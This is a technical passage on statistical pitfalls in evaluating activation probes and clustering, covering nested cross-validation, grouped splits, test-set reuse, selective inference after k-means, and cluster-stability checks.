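In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied nested cross-validation to probes that detect whether an answer is factually correct. They used right and wrong answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Their pipeline compresses each activation to a few dimensions, chosen for how strongly they vary with the label, and then trains a linear probe. They used the inner folds to choose the number of dimensions from ten options between 1 and 16.

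| Model | Nested AUROC | Standard AUROC | Standard minus nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | +0.005 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | −0.026 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that their choice of settings doesn't inflate the results. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard figures use a fixed eight dimensions instead of the best of the ten options, so they contain no inflation from picking the best score. Eight was also a poor choice for GPT-2-Large, since the GPT-2 models did best with three dimensions in a separate comparison. This probably explains why its nested score is higher.

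The difference for Qwen2-7B is too small to interpret. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across folds, and *Validating the validation* reports simulations in which this kind of spread considerably understates the real uncertainty. It is also unclear whether the check covers the choice of layer. The main text says the inner folds were used to choose the layer too, but the appendix lists only the number of dimensions. If the layer was chosen beforehand on the same questions, both columns have the same optimistic bias, and comparing them can't reveal it.

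Still, choosing the best of ten dimensions should inflate the AUROC only slightly. With 817 right and 817 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.0075. If the ten options were equally good and independent, the best would score about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.012, too high by chance. The actual inflation is smaller because probes with similar numbers of dimensions, such as seven and eight, make nearly the same predictions, so their chance errors are also similar.

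A small gap between nested and standard results for the number of dimensions does not justify selecting latents outside the folds. There are about 10⁹⁹ ways to choose 32 latents out of 16,384, and each choice gives a different classifier. Chance should inflate the result of the luckiest of *m* candidates by at most about √(2 ln *m*) standard errors, which is 2.1 for ten candidates and 21 for 10⁹⁹. The score made of 32 random features had an AUROC of 0.97, which was 19 standard errors from chance.

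### Splitting by group

Held-out prompts are only a fair substitute for new ones if they aren't near-copies of the training prompts. Safety datasets contain many near-copies, because researchers often generate prompts by filling in templates. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates with 20 fillings each. If we split them at random into five folds, each held-out prompt will have about 15 prompts from the same template in the training data. A probe that has memorised which templates are unsafe will do well on the held-out prompts but fail on unfamiliar templates.

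The solution is to give every prompt a group label and keep each group within one fold. Cho and colleagues group by question, so the right and wrong answers to a question stay together. In another experiment, they trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on reworded answers to unseen questions. The AUROC was 0.998 on the training answers and 0.926 on the test answers. Most of the rewording consisted of openings such as "Simply put", so the test score would presumably have been closer to 0.998 if versions of the same answer had been on both sides of the split.

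The right group depends on how the data came about:

- Prompts from one template, and paraphrases or translations of one request, belong together.
- So do all turns of a conversation, and all tokens of a prompt if the classifier trains on single tokens.
- If the classifier will face material from new places, each source, such as a published collection of jailbreaks, should be one group. This is a much harder test.

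A prompt can belong to two kinds of group at once. If a dataset combines 100 harmful requests with 20 jailbreak templates, splitting by request alone leaves the same templates in both the training and test sets, and splitting by template alone does the same for requests. To separate both, we could train on 80 requests in 16 templates (1,280 prompts) and test on the other 20 requests in the other four templates (80 prompts). The remaining 640 prompts have to be left out because each combines a training request with a test template, or the reverse.

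Prompts that share a template also provide less evidence than independent prompts. An accuracy of 90% on 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If the prompts instead come from 50 templates, and all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 50 observations and the standard error is about 4 points.

Inner folds need the same grouping as outer folds. Cho and colleagues grouped only the outer folds, so their inner comparison could favour settings that help the probe recognise questions it has seen. The outer scores remain valid, but the chosen number of dimensions may not be the best. Grouping only works for relationships the researcher knows about. Researchers can catch some of the others by searching for pairs of very similar prompts before the split and merging their groups.

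### Reusing a test set

Nested cross-validation can repeat an automated search but not the decisions people make after they see a disappointing result. To account for those decisions, researchers need a held-out test set, but if they check it after each change, they start to fit the classifier to it.

Using held-out examples to select features can inflate held-out accuracy, even if the classifier is never trained on those examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using random data with 10,000 features, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Their simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. The analyst then classified examples by a vote of the 500 remaining features with the strongest training correlations. Accuracy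 on the held-out set was over 63%, although the classifier's true accuracy was 50%.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of prompts that a classifier gets right. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with a tolerance, for example 0.04, add a little random noise to it, and set a budget for the number of times the held-out set may correct the analyst.
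2. For each question, compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than the tolerance, plus fresh noise, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average with some noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the tolerance.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

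The noise ensures that no single held-out example has much effect on any answer, so the analyst can't tailor a classifier to those examples. In the experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, and answers within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used looser settings than the proof needs. Probes on activations pose another problem because they often classify their training prompts perfectly. When they do, the training and held-out averages would differ every time and use up the budget. The theorem allows any other estimate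 in place of the training average, so a cross-validated estimate would work.

A simpler option is to tell the researcher only whether each classifier passes or fails on the test set. For a classifier fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on 2,000 independent test prompts exceeds its true accuracy by at least five percentage points is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Ten pass-or-fail results can come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, and each sequence leads the researcher to at most one next classifier. By an argument that Dwork and colleagues use, the chance of such an error for that next classifier is at most 1,024 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.6%. If the researcher saw the exact accuracy each time, there would be about 10³³ possible sequences, and the bound would be useless.

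The harm from reusing a test set depends on what people use it for. In Dwork and colleagues' experiment, checking thousands of features against the test set raised the score by 13 points. In Cawley and Talbot's, letting test examples influence only two settings raised it by at most 1.2 points. Selecting latents is closer to Dwork's case, while comparing a few finished classifiers on the same few thousand prompts is probably closer to Cawley and Talbot's. Neither experiment used language model activations, so these figures are only a rough guide.

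### Locking the pipeline

The safest way to use a test set is to make every choice first, then run the test once. Medical researchers adopted this as formal advice after a scandal at Duke University, which had run clinical trials using tests based on gene activity. The underlying research by Anil Potti had passed peer review and internal review, according to Duke Chronicle's *IOM promotes 'roadmap' for genomics research* (2012). In 2010, an investigation into Potti's credentials led others to re-examine his papers, where they found central problems. The US National Cancer Institute asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, how such tests should be developed. The Duke researchers then began to retract papers, and Duke eventually ended the trials.

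The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) recommends that researchers specify the whole computational procedure and keep it "locked down" through all later stages. Ideally, they should then confirm it on an independent set of samples. They may proceed without this confirmation in exceptional cases, but the test is then more likely to fail later. Locking was one of several recommendations, and the report also identified failures in scientific collaboration, journal review, regulatory oversight and the handling of conflicts of interest.

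For a classifier built on activations, the locked record should include the exact version of the language model, the prompt format, the layer and token position, the SAE weights, the scaling constants, the centroids, the selected latents with their weights, and the threshold. It should also state which prompts count as unsafe, which prompts the researcher will exclude, and the main performance measure, because changing any of these after the test can make a poor result look better. A colleague can withhold the test labels until the record is complete.

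If the classifier fails and the researcher changes it, the test set has become a validation set, and the next version needs new test prompts. The old test result also no longer applies after an update to the language model, because the update changes the activations even if the classifier's own files stay the same.

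## Testing whether clusters differ after clustering

If you draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and split them at their mean, the upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. K-means with two clusters makes almost the same split. The means differ by 1.6, but the standard deviation within each half is only 0.6, because each half is missing one side of the curve. A t-test divides the difference in means by its standard error, here 0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.12, and gives a t-statistic of about 13. For two groups fixed in advance, the p-value would be around 10⁻²³, but here all the numbers came from one group and were split by value.

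The t-test is only valid if the groups don't depend on the numbers it compares. Here k-means used those same numbers to form the groups, so the test is circular.

### Why a fresh sample doesn't help

Testing on a held-out sample exposes a latent that a researcher selected by luck, but it doesn't solve this problem. Suppose we draw another 100 numbers from the same bell curve and assign each to the nearer of the old centroids, 0.8 and −0.8. Numbers above 0 join the upper cluster and numbers below 0 join the lower one. The cluster means again differ by about 1.6, and the t-statistic is again about 13. Although the centroids came from old data, each new number's cluster still depends on its own value, and the test compares those same values.

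Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) showed in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that the standard test for a difference between clusters can reject the null hypothesis far too often, even on held-out data. They simulated 2,000 datasets, each containing 100 points from one two-dimensional bell curve. They clustered a training set, assigned each test point to a cluster based on its three nearest training points, and compared the clusters using only the test points.

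A held-out sample gives a valid test if the clusters are compared on something that was not used to assign prompts to them, such as a label for harm. Suppose we assign 200 new prompts to two existing clusters by their activations, and 60 of the 100 prompts in one cluster are unsafe, compared with 40 of the 100 in the other. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a difference of 20 points has a p-value of about 0.005. This p-value is valid because both clusters would have the same expected share of unsafe prompts if harm were unrelated to the activations. The test would also be valid on the original prompts if the labels had no influence on the clustering or on which clusters we compare. Otherwise, new prompts are necessary.

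This comparison is usually the one that matters for a safety classifier, but even clusters that divide a continuum arbitrarily can pass it. A researcher who claims that the model represents two distinct kinds of request needs another test.

### The selective p-value

Gao and colleagues keep all the data together and change what they compare the result with. They consider only datasets on which the algorithm would return the same two clusters, and calculate how often the clusters would be at least this far apart if their true means were equal. A test of this kind controls the selective type I error, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis given that the data led the researcher to test it:

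$$\Pr(\text{reject } H_0 \mid \text{the clustering returned these two clusters}) \le \alpha$$

The test models each point as a true mean, which can differ between points, plus Gaussian noise. The null hypothesis is that the average true mean is the same in both clusters. For the bell curve, every point has a true mean of 0, so the null hypothesis is true however we split the data.

The full set of such datasets depends on unknown true means, so Gao and colleagues let only one quantity vary, the distance φ between the two centroids. The test works as follows:

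1. Measure the observed distance *d* between the centroids.
2. Slide the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centroids, without changing their shapes or moving any other point.
3. Find the set *S* of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters.
4. Take the distribution that φ would have for groups fixed in advance, and remove everything outside *S*. The p-value is the share of what remains that lies at or above *d*.

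In symbols,

$$p = \Pr(\phi \ge d \mid \phi \in S), \qquad \phi \sim \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n_1}+\tfrac{1}{n_2}}\;\chi_q$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the cluster sizes, and χ_q is the distribution of the length of a list of *q* independent standard normal numbers. For hierarchical clustering, which starts with single points and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, Gao and colleagues can calculate *S* exactly.

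For the bell curve, φ is 0.2 times the absolute value of a standard normal variable. The observed distance of 1.6 is eight times that scale, and without clustering, the chance of a distance at least that large is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the points near the middle are only about 0.025 apart, so even a slight shift moves one across the boundary. Suppose k-means returns the same halves only when their centroids are at least 1.57 apart. Without clustering, the chance of a distance of at least 1.57 is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The selective p-value is the first chance divided by the second, about 0.3, so the difference is unremarkable.

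Now suppose we have two real groups of 50 points, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose means are 6 apart. The points closest to the boundary are typically about 0.5 from it, so we can push the centroids to within about 5 of each other before any point changes cluster. The selective p-value is then about 10⁻⁶⁰. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the clusters could move much closer together, relative to the noise, without changing any point's cluster.

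### K-means and single features

With k-means, the set *S* is harder to calculate, because many different sequences of assignments can end in the same clusters. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) therefore consider only datasets on which every round of k-means would make the same assignments as on the real data. Each point must be closer to its own centroid than to any other, and each of these comparisons is a quadratic inequality in φ. With 1,000 prompts, 20 clusters and 30 rounds after the initial assignment, there are about 620,000 inequalities, which a computer can solve directly.

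In one example, k-means divides 30 points in two dimensions into three clusters. The two tested centroids are 4.37 apart, and k-means would assign the points the same way at every step if that distance were anything above 3.59. Assuming ten points in each cluster, the standard test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ and the selective test about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The difference is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker than it first seemed.

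The researcher must either choose the pair of clusters without looking at the data or test every pair, which means 190 pairs for 20 clusters. Choosing a pair from the data, such as the closest two clusters, is another selection that the basic test does not account for. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (Yun and He, 2024) provides one test for several pairs at once, and versions that account for some ways of choosing pairs after seeing the clusters.

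Researchers often want to know which features distinguish two clusters, for example to name the clusters. In *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, Chen and Gao (2023) simulated 150 points with ten correlated features, only two of which differed between the true groups. They ran k-means and tested features that had no true difference. Over 1,500 simulated datasets, the p-values from the standard test were far too small.

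The selective test moves the clusters together or apart along the tested feature and shifts correlated features in proportion. If a second feature has the same variance and a correlation of 0.4 with the tested feature, changing the difference between clusters by 1 on the tested feature changes it by 0.4 on the second. The test computes the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to differences that leave the clustering unchanged. In the simulations, these p-values were uniform between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no difference.

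### When the covariance is unknown

These tests require the covariance of the noise, meaning how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Gao and colleagues, like Chen and Witten, assume that all features have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, examined violations of this assumption. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, the k-means test with a single estimated variance typically rejected 17% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, and 69% in the worst setting.

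Estimating the full covariance from the clustered data causes other problems. K-means makes the spread within clusters artificially small, as in the bell curve example, where it was 0.6 instead of 1. With an estimate based on this spread, the k-means test rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses. The spread of all the data around the overall mean is too large if there are real groups. For example, two equal groups with a variance of 1 and means 6 apart have an overall variance of 10. In one simulation, the k-means test detected only 18% of real differences with an estimate based on the overall spread, compared with 78% with the true covariance.

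Chen and Gao's October 2026 test avoids estimating the covariance. It takes the points in the two tested clusters, subtracts their common mean, and factors the resulting matrix *Z* as

$$Z = QH$$

The matrix *H* contains the points' observed spread and correlations, and *Q* describes how the points are arranged once these are removed. If all the points come from one Gaussian distribution, every possible *Q* is equally likely, whatever the true covariance. The test can therefore compare the real arrangement with random ones:

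1. Rotate *Q* by a random amount and rebuild the data with the same *H*. The points move, but their mean and covariance stay the same.
2. Run the clustering on the rebuilt data, and accept the move only if it returns the same two clusters.
3. Repeat this to produce a path of several thousand arrangements, with the real data at a random position on it.
4. Calculate the share of arrangements in which the clusters are at least as far apart as in the real data, relative to the covariance within them. This share is the p-value.

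Placing the real data at a random position keeps the test valid even if the path is short, but a short path makes real differences harder to detect. The null hypothesis is stricter than before because it requires all points in both clusters to have the same true mean, not just equal cluster averages.

Across Chen and Gao's main simulations, the standard test rejected between 85% and 100% of true null hypotheses. In the simulation where the k-means test with the overall estimate detected 18% of real differences, the new test detected 99% and rejected 5.7% of true null hypotheses. The new test also works with any clustering algorithm that always gives the same result on the same data. This could include a procedure that tries every number of clusters from 4 to 12 with fixed random seeds and keeps the one with the best silhouette score.

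One of their applications used data similar to language-model activations. They represented reviews of medicines as 384-dimensional text embeddings and reduced these to 20 principal components calculated from other reviews. K-means divided 300 reviews of medicines for depression, birth control and acne into three clusters that nearly matched the three conditions. All three pairs of clusters differed significantly, with selective p-values of 0.005 or less.

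They then split 75 negative reviews of birth control into two clusters. The standard test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, and the selective test gave 0.14. The selective result doesn't show that the reviews contain only one kind of complaint, since a test on 75 reviews could miss a modest difference.

Holding more of the data fixed makes a test faster but less sensitive. Chen and Gao also offer a faster version of their test that varies only one number. They compared the two versions on gene measurements from 72 leukaemia patients, which k-means had split into one cluster of mostly myeloid leukaemia and two of mostly B-cell leukaemia. The full test distinguished the myeloid cluster from each of the others, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.015. The faster version gave 0.97 and 0.21 for the same comparisons, so it failed to detect a well-known difference between diseases. A large selective p-value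 can therefore result from a weak test as well as from an absence of groups.

### Data thinning

Data thinning divides every number into two independent parts, so that a researcher can cluster the data using one part and test the clusters on the other. Each prompt appears in both parts and keeps its cluster, so there is no need to assign new points. For a number *x* with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ, we draw a standard normal number *z* and calculate

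$$a = \frac{x + \sigma z}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{x - \sigma z}{2}$$

If *x* is 3, σ is 1 and *z* is 0.8, then *a* is 1.9 and *b* is 1.1. The two parts add up to the original number, but their noise is independent. If we thin all 100 numbers from the bell curve and split them by *a*, the two halves will differ in *b* only by chance, so a t-test on *b* is valid. Thinning also makes real differences weaker relative to the noise in each part, by a factor of about 1.4.

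The two parts are independent only if the assumed σ is correct. Their covariance is a quarter of the true variance minus the assumed variance. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.5 for the bell curve when it is really 1, the parts have a correlation of 0.6. Splitting by *a* then also separates *b*, and the t-test on *b* gives a t-statistic of about 5.5 even though there is only one group.

Thinning Gaussian data with many features requires knowing the full covariance. Chen and Gao cite a proof by Dharamshi and colleagues that no method can split a single Gaussian observation into independent parts without it. Several observations can be split together into independent parts without the covariance, but each part then mixes the observations, so a prompt clustered in one part has no counterpart in the other. Chen and Gao also tried thinning with the covariance of all the data around the overall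 mean. This controlled false positives in their simulations but was too conservative, rejecting only about 2% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level.

It isn't clear what would count as noise in activations. Running the same prompt through the same model again gives essentially the same activations, so there is no measurement error to estimate from repeated runs. The only available noise is the variation between prompts, and its covariance is unknown. Chen and Gao's 2026 test is therefore a better starting point than thinning.

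### How well the tests fit activations

Even a valid rejection doesn't prove that there are distinct groups. If the true means of the prompts vary smoothly, for example from mild to extreme requests, the two ends of the range differ, so the null hypothesis is false. Chen and Gao's test can also reject because the data aren't Gaussian. At most, it shows that a single Gaussian distribution doesn't describe the prompts in both clusters.

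Non-Gaussian data are a particular problem with sparse autoencoder latents, which are never negative and usually zero. In Chen and Gao's simulations, setting 5% of the entries to zero raised the false rejection rate after k-means to at most 7.1%. But if 100 of 16,384 latents are active on a prompt, more than 99% are zero. A latent that is zero on 90% of prompts and between 2 and 4 on the rest will form two well-separated clusters by itself. Rejecting the null hypothesis there would only confirm that the latent is sparse. Raw activations, or principal components that combine many entries, are probably closer to Gaussian. When Chen and Gao used distributions with more extreme values than a Gaussian, their test remained valid after k-means but not after hierarchical clustering.

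The tests also assume that the points are independent, but tokens from the same prompt are not, and neither are prompts from the same template. Dependent points provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, and clusters of tokens may simply correspond to individual prompts. Using one activation per prompt and one prompt per template avoids the most obvious dependence. González-Delgado and colleagues extended the selective tests to dependent observations, but their method needs a covariance that is known or estimated separately.

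Another obstacle is the number of dimensions. Chen and Gao's test requires the two tested clusters to contain at least two more points than there are features. For activations of 4,096 numbers, that means 4,098 prompts in the two clusters, or about 41,000 overall if there are 20 clusters of equal size. Reducing the activations to 20 principal components lowers the minimum to 22 prompts, although a test on so few would detect only large differences. The test also can't detect differences that this reduction removes, so a large p-value applies only to those 20 components.

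Researchers who cluster SAE latents can also use the test in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026). It runs data through a neural network trained on separate data, clusters the outputs with k-means, and tests whether the clusters differ in a single input feature. Like many SAEs, the network uses a function that sets negative values to zero, so as the clusters move together or apart, its outputs change in straight lines that bend only where a unit switches on or off. Within each straight stretch, the k-means conditions are quadratic inequalities, as in Chen and Witten's test. The test checks each stretch and collects those where k-means returns the same final clusters, whatever its intermediate steps. This made the test more sensitive than a version that used only the stretch containing the real data.

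Simulations with no real groups used 100 to 500 points and 250 to 1,000 input features, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. The selective test kept false rejections within the 5% limit, but the standard test exceeded it in every setting.

A pretrained SAE fits this design, but the test would compare entries of the raw activation instead of the latents the researcher wants to interpret. The test also requires the covariance of the activations. An SAE is much larger than the networks in these experiments, which had 128 outputs or fewer. With 1,000 prompts in the tested clusters and 16,384 latents, the test could have to check up to 16 million bends for each feature. If the researcher trained the SAE on the same prompts, the test wouldn't be valid, because it doesn't account for the training.

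A related method by Miyata and colleagues (2026) handles clustering pipelines with several steps, and Mizui and colleagues adapted part of their procedure from it. According to Chen and Gao, both methods require a covariance that is known or estimated from the data. All the selective tests also require an exact rule for each choice that shaped the clusters, so that a computer can check whether different data would have led to the same result. A researcher who picked the number of clusters that looked most natural across several plots can't supply that rule. The remaining option is to fix the procedure, then run it and the selective test on new prompts.

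## Checking that clusters are real and repeatable

A selective p-value tests whether two particular clusters have different means. A researcher who builds a classifier on clusters usually also wants to know whether the same clusters would appear with other prompts or another random seed, whether the prompts form more than one group at all, and if so, how many. These questions need separate tests, because a clustering can do well on one and badly on another. For example, k-means splits a single bell curve in almost the same place every time, so the two halves are repeatable even though there is only one group.

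### Do the same clusters come back?

Cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 7 in the next, so we can't compare two clusterings by their cluster numbers. The usual solution is to look at pairs of prompts. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree, either by putting both prompts in the same cluster or by separating them. Suppose two runs divide ten prompts like this:

| | Run 2, cluster A | Run 2, cluster B | Total |
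|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, cluster A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Run 1, cluster B | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 45 pairs, both runs put 12 together and 17 apart, so the Rand index is 29/45, or 0.64. That sounds respectable, but random clusters of the same sizes would score 0.51 on average. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *A* and *B* are the numbers of pairs that each run put in the same cluster, *S* is the number that both runs did, and *E* is the value of *S* expected by chance. In the example, *A* and *B* are both 20, *E* is 8.9, and the index is (12 − 8.9)/(20 − 8.9) = 0.28. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

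A single index for the whole clustering can be high even when one cluster is unreliable. Christian Hennig's method measures the stability of each cluster separately. We draw a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original set of prompts but drawn from it with replacement. It contains about 63% of the original prompts, some of them more than once. We cluster this sample and find the new cluster that best matches the old one. We measure the match with the Jaccard index, which is the number of prompts in both clusters divided by the number in either. If the sample includes 32 different prompts from the old cluster, the best new cluster has 36 different prompts, and 28 are in both, the index is 28/(32 + 36 − 28) = 0.70. We repeat this about 100 times and average the results. By a common rule of thumb, a cluster is considered stable if its average is at least 0.75 and doubtful if it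 is below 0.6.

Tibshirani and Walther's prediction strength uses two separate halves of the data instead:

1. Cluster the training half and the test half separately, with the same number of clusters *k*.
2. Assign each test prompt to the nearest centroid from the training half.
3. For each test cluster, calculate the share of its pairs that these centroids also put together.
4. Take the lowest share among the test clusters.

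In symbols,

$$\text{ps}(k) = \min_{j}\ \frac{\text{pairs in test cluster } j \text{ that share a training centroid}}{n_j(n_j - 1)/2}$$

where *n*ⱼ is the size of test cluster *j*. If the training centroids divide a test cluster of ten prompts into eight and two, they keep 28 + 1 = 29 of its 45 pairs together, a share of 0.64. The recommended choice is the largest *k* with a prediction strength of at least 0.8 or 0.9, so this *k* would fail even if every other test cluster stayed whole.

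### Why stable clusters may not be real

With enough data, clusters can pass a stability test even when there is only one group. For example, if we use k-means to split each of two independent samples of 100 numbers from a bell curve into two clusters, the boundaries typically differ by about 0.19 standard deviations, and the two clusterings disagree on roughly 7% of new numbers. With samples of 10,000, they disagree on less than 1%. The adjusted Rand index rises from about 0.7 to 0.97, and the prediction strength from just under 0.8 to 0.97.

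In her 2010 review *Clustering Stability*, Ulrike von Luxburg explained why a clustering can be stable even when it doesn't match the real groups. If k-means always finds the best solution for a given *k*, then with enough data it will be stable whenever there is a single best solution, whether or not *k* is the number of real groups. It will be unstable if several solutions are equally good, which usually happens because the data are symmetrical. For example, a round cloud of points has no single best division into two, because any line through the centre works equally well. If the cloud is stretched, k-means will reliably cut it across the middle, even though it is still one group.

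A clustering can be stable with the wrong number of clusters, even when the data contains real groups. For example, if three groups lie on a line at 0, 5 and 20, k-means with two clusters will merge the first two every time.

Choosing the most stable *k* often works in practice because k-means doesn't always find the best solution. If the data has three well-separated groups and *k* is four, one random start may split the first group and another may split the third, so the clusters change from run to run. Von Luxburg's review therefore gives some support for treating instability as a sign that *k* is too large, but not for treating stability as proof that the groups are real.

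Consensus clustering, a method genomics researchers often use to find subtypes of cancer, can produce stable clusters even in data with no real groups. The method clusters many random subsamples, often 80% of the data each, and records how often each pair of samples ends up together. A heatmap of these rates shows sharp blocks if the clusters are stable. Simulations published in 2014 applied the method to about 300 points spread over a disc and 100 points on a square grid, with no groups in either. The heatmaps still showed clear blocks for several values of *k*. On the square, four clusters were the most stable, probably because one formed at each corner. The overlap between subsamples also makes clusters look more stable, since any two 80% subsamples share at least 60% of the data.

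A more realistic test used gene measurements from 202 brain tumours, which an earlier study had divided into four subtypes. The researchers simulated data with the same correlations between genes but only one group. Consensus clustering still produced a heatmap with four blocks, as sharp as those for the tumour data, so the blocks weren't evidence for the subtypes. The subtypes may still be real, because other measures found more structure in the tumours than in the simulations.

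They also examined a common way of confirming clusters on new data. From one simulated dataset, they took the 551 genes that best distinguished its four meaningless clusters. In nine other simulated datasets, the same genes again formed four neat blocks, because correlated genes rise and fall together whether or not there are groups. Latents that respond to related words are also correlated, so a researcher who reuses the most distinctive latents on new prompts could see meaningless clusters appear to replicate in the same way.

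### Is there more than one group?

To test for groups, we need to know how well the same algorithm would divide data that have none. The gap statistic makes this comparison with *W*ₖ, the total squared distance between points and their centroids. This total falls as *k* increases even without groups, so we compare the fall with the fall in data spread evenly over a box:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{E}^{*}[\log W_k] - \log W_k$$

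The first term is the average over datasets simulated from the box. The standard rule is to choose the smallest *k* for which Gap(*k*) is at least Gap(*k* + 1) minus one standard error of the simulation.

Splitting evenly spread numbers in half divides *W* by 4, so its logarithm falls by 1.39. Splitting a bell curve in half divides *W* by only 2.75, so the logarithm falls by 1.01. The gap therefore falls by about 0.37 from one cluster to two, and the rule correctly gives one cluster. For two groups with a variance of 1 and means 6 apart, splitting divides *W* by 10. The logarithm falls by 2.30, the gap rises by 0.92, and the rule ranks two clusters above one.

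The rule is less reliable with many correlated features. In the 2014 simulations, it chose three clusters for each of four example datasets, which had one, two, three and four groups respectively. A box is also a poor model of unclustered data that are concentrated in the middle.

SigClust, a test by Liu, Hayes, Nobel and Marron, compares the data with a single Gaussian distribution instead. It works as follows:

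1. Divide the data into two clusters and calculate the cluster index, which is *W*₂/*W*₁, the share of the total variation that remains within the clusters.
2. Estimate the covariance of the data.
3. Simulate many datasets of the same size from one Gaussian distribution with that covariance, divide each into two clusters, and calculate its index.
4. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with an index at least as low as the real one.

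The bell curve has an index of about 0.36, like any other one-dimensional Gaussian, so SigClust provides no evidence against a single group. The two groups with means 6 apart have an index of 0.10, which a single Gaussian would almost never produce.

With more features, the index depends on how much of the variance lies along the most variable direction. If that share is *v*, splitting a large Gaussian sample across this direction gives an index of about 1 − 0.64*v*. For activations with *v* = 0.1, that is 0.94, so a high index isn't by itself evidence against groups and has to be compared with the simulations. A few hundred prompts can't determine the covariance of 4,096 features, so SigClust assumes a few strong directions plus noise of equal size in every other direction. As with Chen and Gao's test, a rejection shows only that a single Gaussian doesn't fit, which can happen without groups.

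### How many groups are there?

Even when groups clearly exist, their number can be uncertain. In one set of 62 lymphoma samples from three diagnoses, different methods have found two, three or four clusters. Each answer may be reasonable if the groups are nested. For example, harmful prompts could form two groups, weapons and fraud, and the fraud group could divide into phishing and fake invoices, so either two or three clusters could be reasonable.

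Methods for choosing the number of clusters also have biases. One measure for consensus clustering, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops improving the result much, gave four clusters whether the simulated data had one, two, three or four groups. The silhouette score usually gave too few. The proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC) performed best in that comparison. PAC is the share of pairs of data points that are clustered together in an intermediate fraction of runs, for example between 10% and 90%. A low PAC means that nearly all pairs are either almost always together or almost always apart.

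John, Watson and colleagues (2020) found in *M3C* that consensus clustering is biased towards larger numbers of clusters and produces many false positives. The documentation for their software, also called *M3C*, describes the same bias in PAC (the proportion of ambiguous clustering). With more clusters, fewer pairs of points are grouped together, so more pairs are reliably apart and PAC can fall even if the clustering is no better. To correct for this, John and colleagues simulate single-group data for each *k* and measure how far the real result departs from the simulated results. This makes different values of *k* comparable and makes it possible to conclude that there is only one group.

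### The depression biotypes

Psychiatrists have long suspected that depression covers several conditions with different biological causes. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, reported four subtypes, which they called biotypes, based on scans of brain activity at rest. Their pipeline had the same parts as many pipelines for activations:

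1. Measure the correlation in activity between every pair of 258 brain regions, which gives about 33,000 connectivity features per person.
2. In 220 patients, keep the features that correlate with at least one of 17 symptoms at p < 0.005. Fewer than 200 features remained.
3. Use canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of the features and a weighted sum of the symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. The first two pairs of sums had very high correlations, and one was related to loss of pleasure and the other to anxiety.
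4. Cluster the patients by their two connectivity scores. The result was four clusters, each with between 20% and 34% of the patients.
5. For each cluster, train a classifier to distinguish its patients from healthy people.

Drysdale and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the brain, three clustering options and three types of classifier, using cross-validation on 711 people. The best combination was 89.2% accurate. The chosen classifiers were 86.2% accurate on 477 other people. Accuracy exceeded 95% when they applied stricter checks on scan quality and left out the 10% of people with the most ambiguous scores.

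The biotypes also seemed stable and useful. Of 50 patients who had a second scan a few weeks later, 90% were assigned to the same biotype again. Among 124 patients treated with magnetic stimulation of the brain, 33 of the 40 in biotype 1 improved, but only 8 of the 27 in biotype 4.

All these results could occur without four distinct groups. If patients lie on a continuum and stay in roughly the same place, most will be assigned to the same cluster twice. If treatment works better at one end of the continuum, the clusters will have different response rates. Drysdale and colleagues chose four clusters because this gave the highest ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them, while leaving enough patients in each. They did not test whether a single group could produce a similar ratio.

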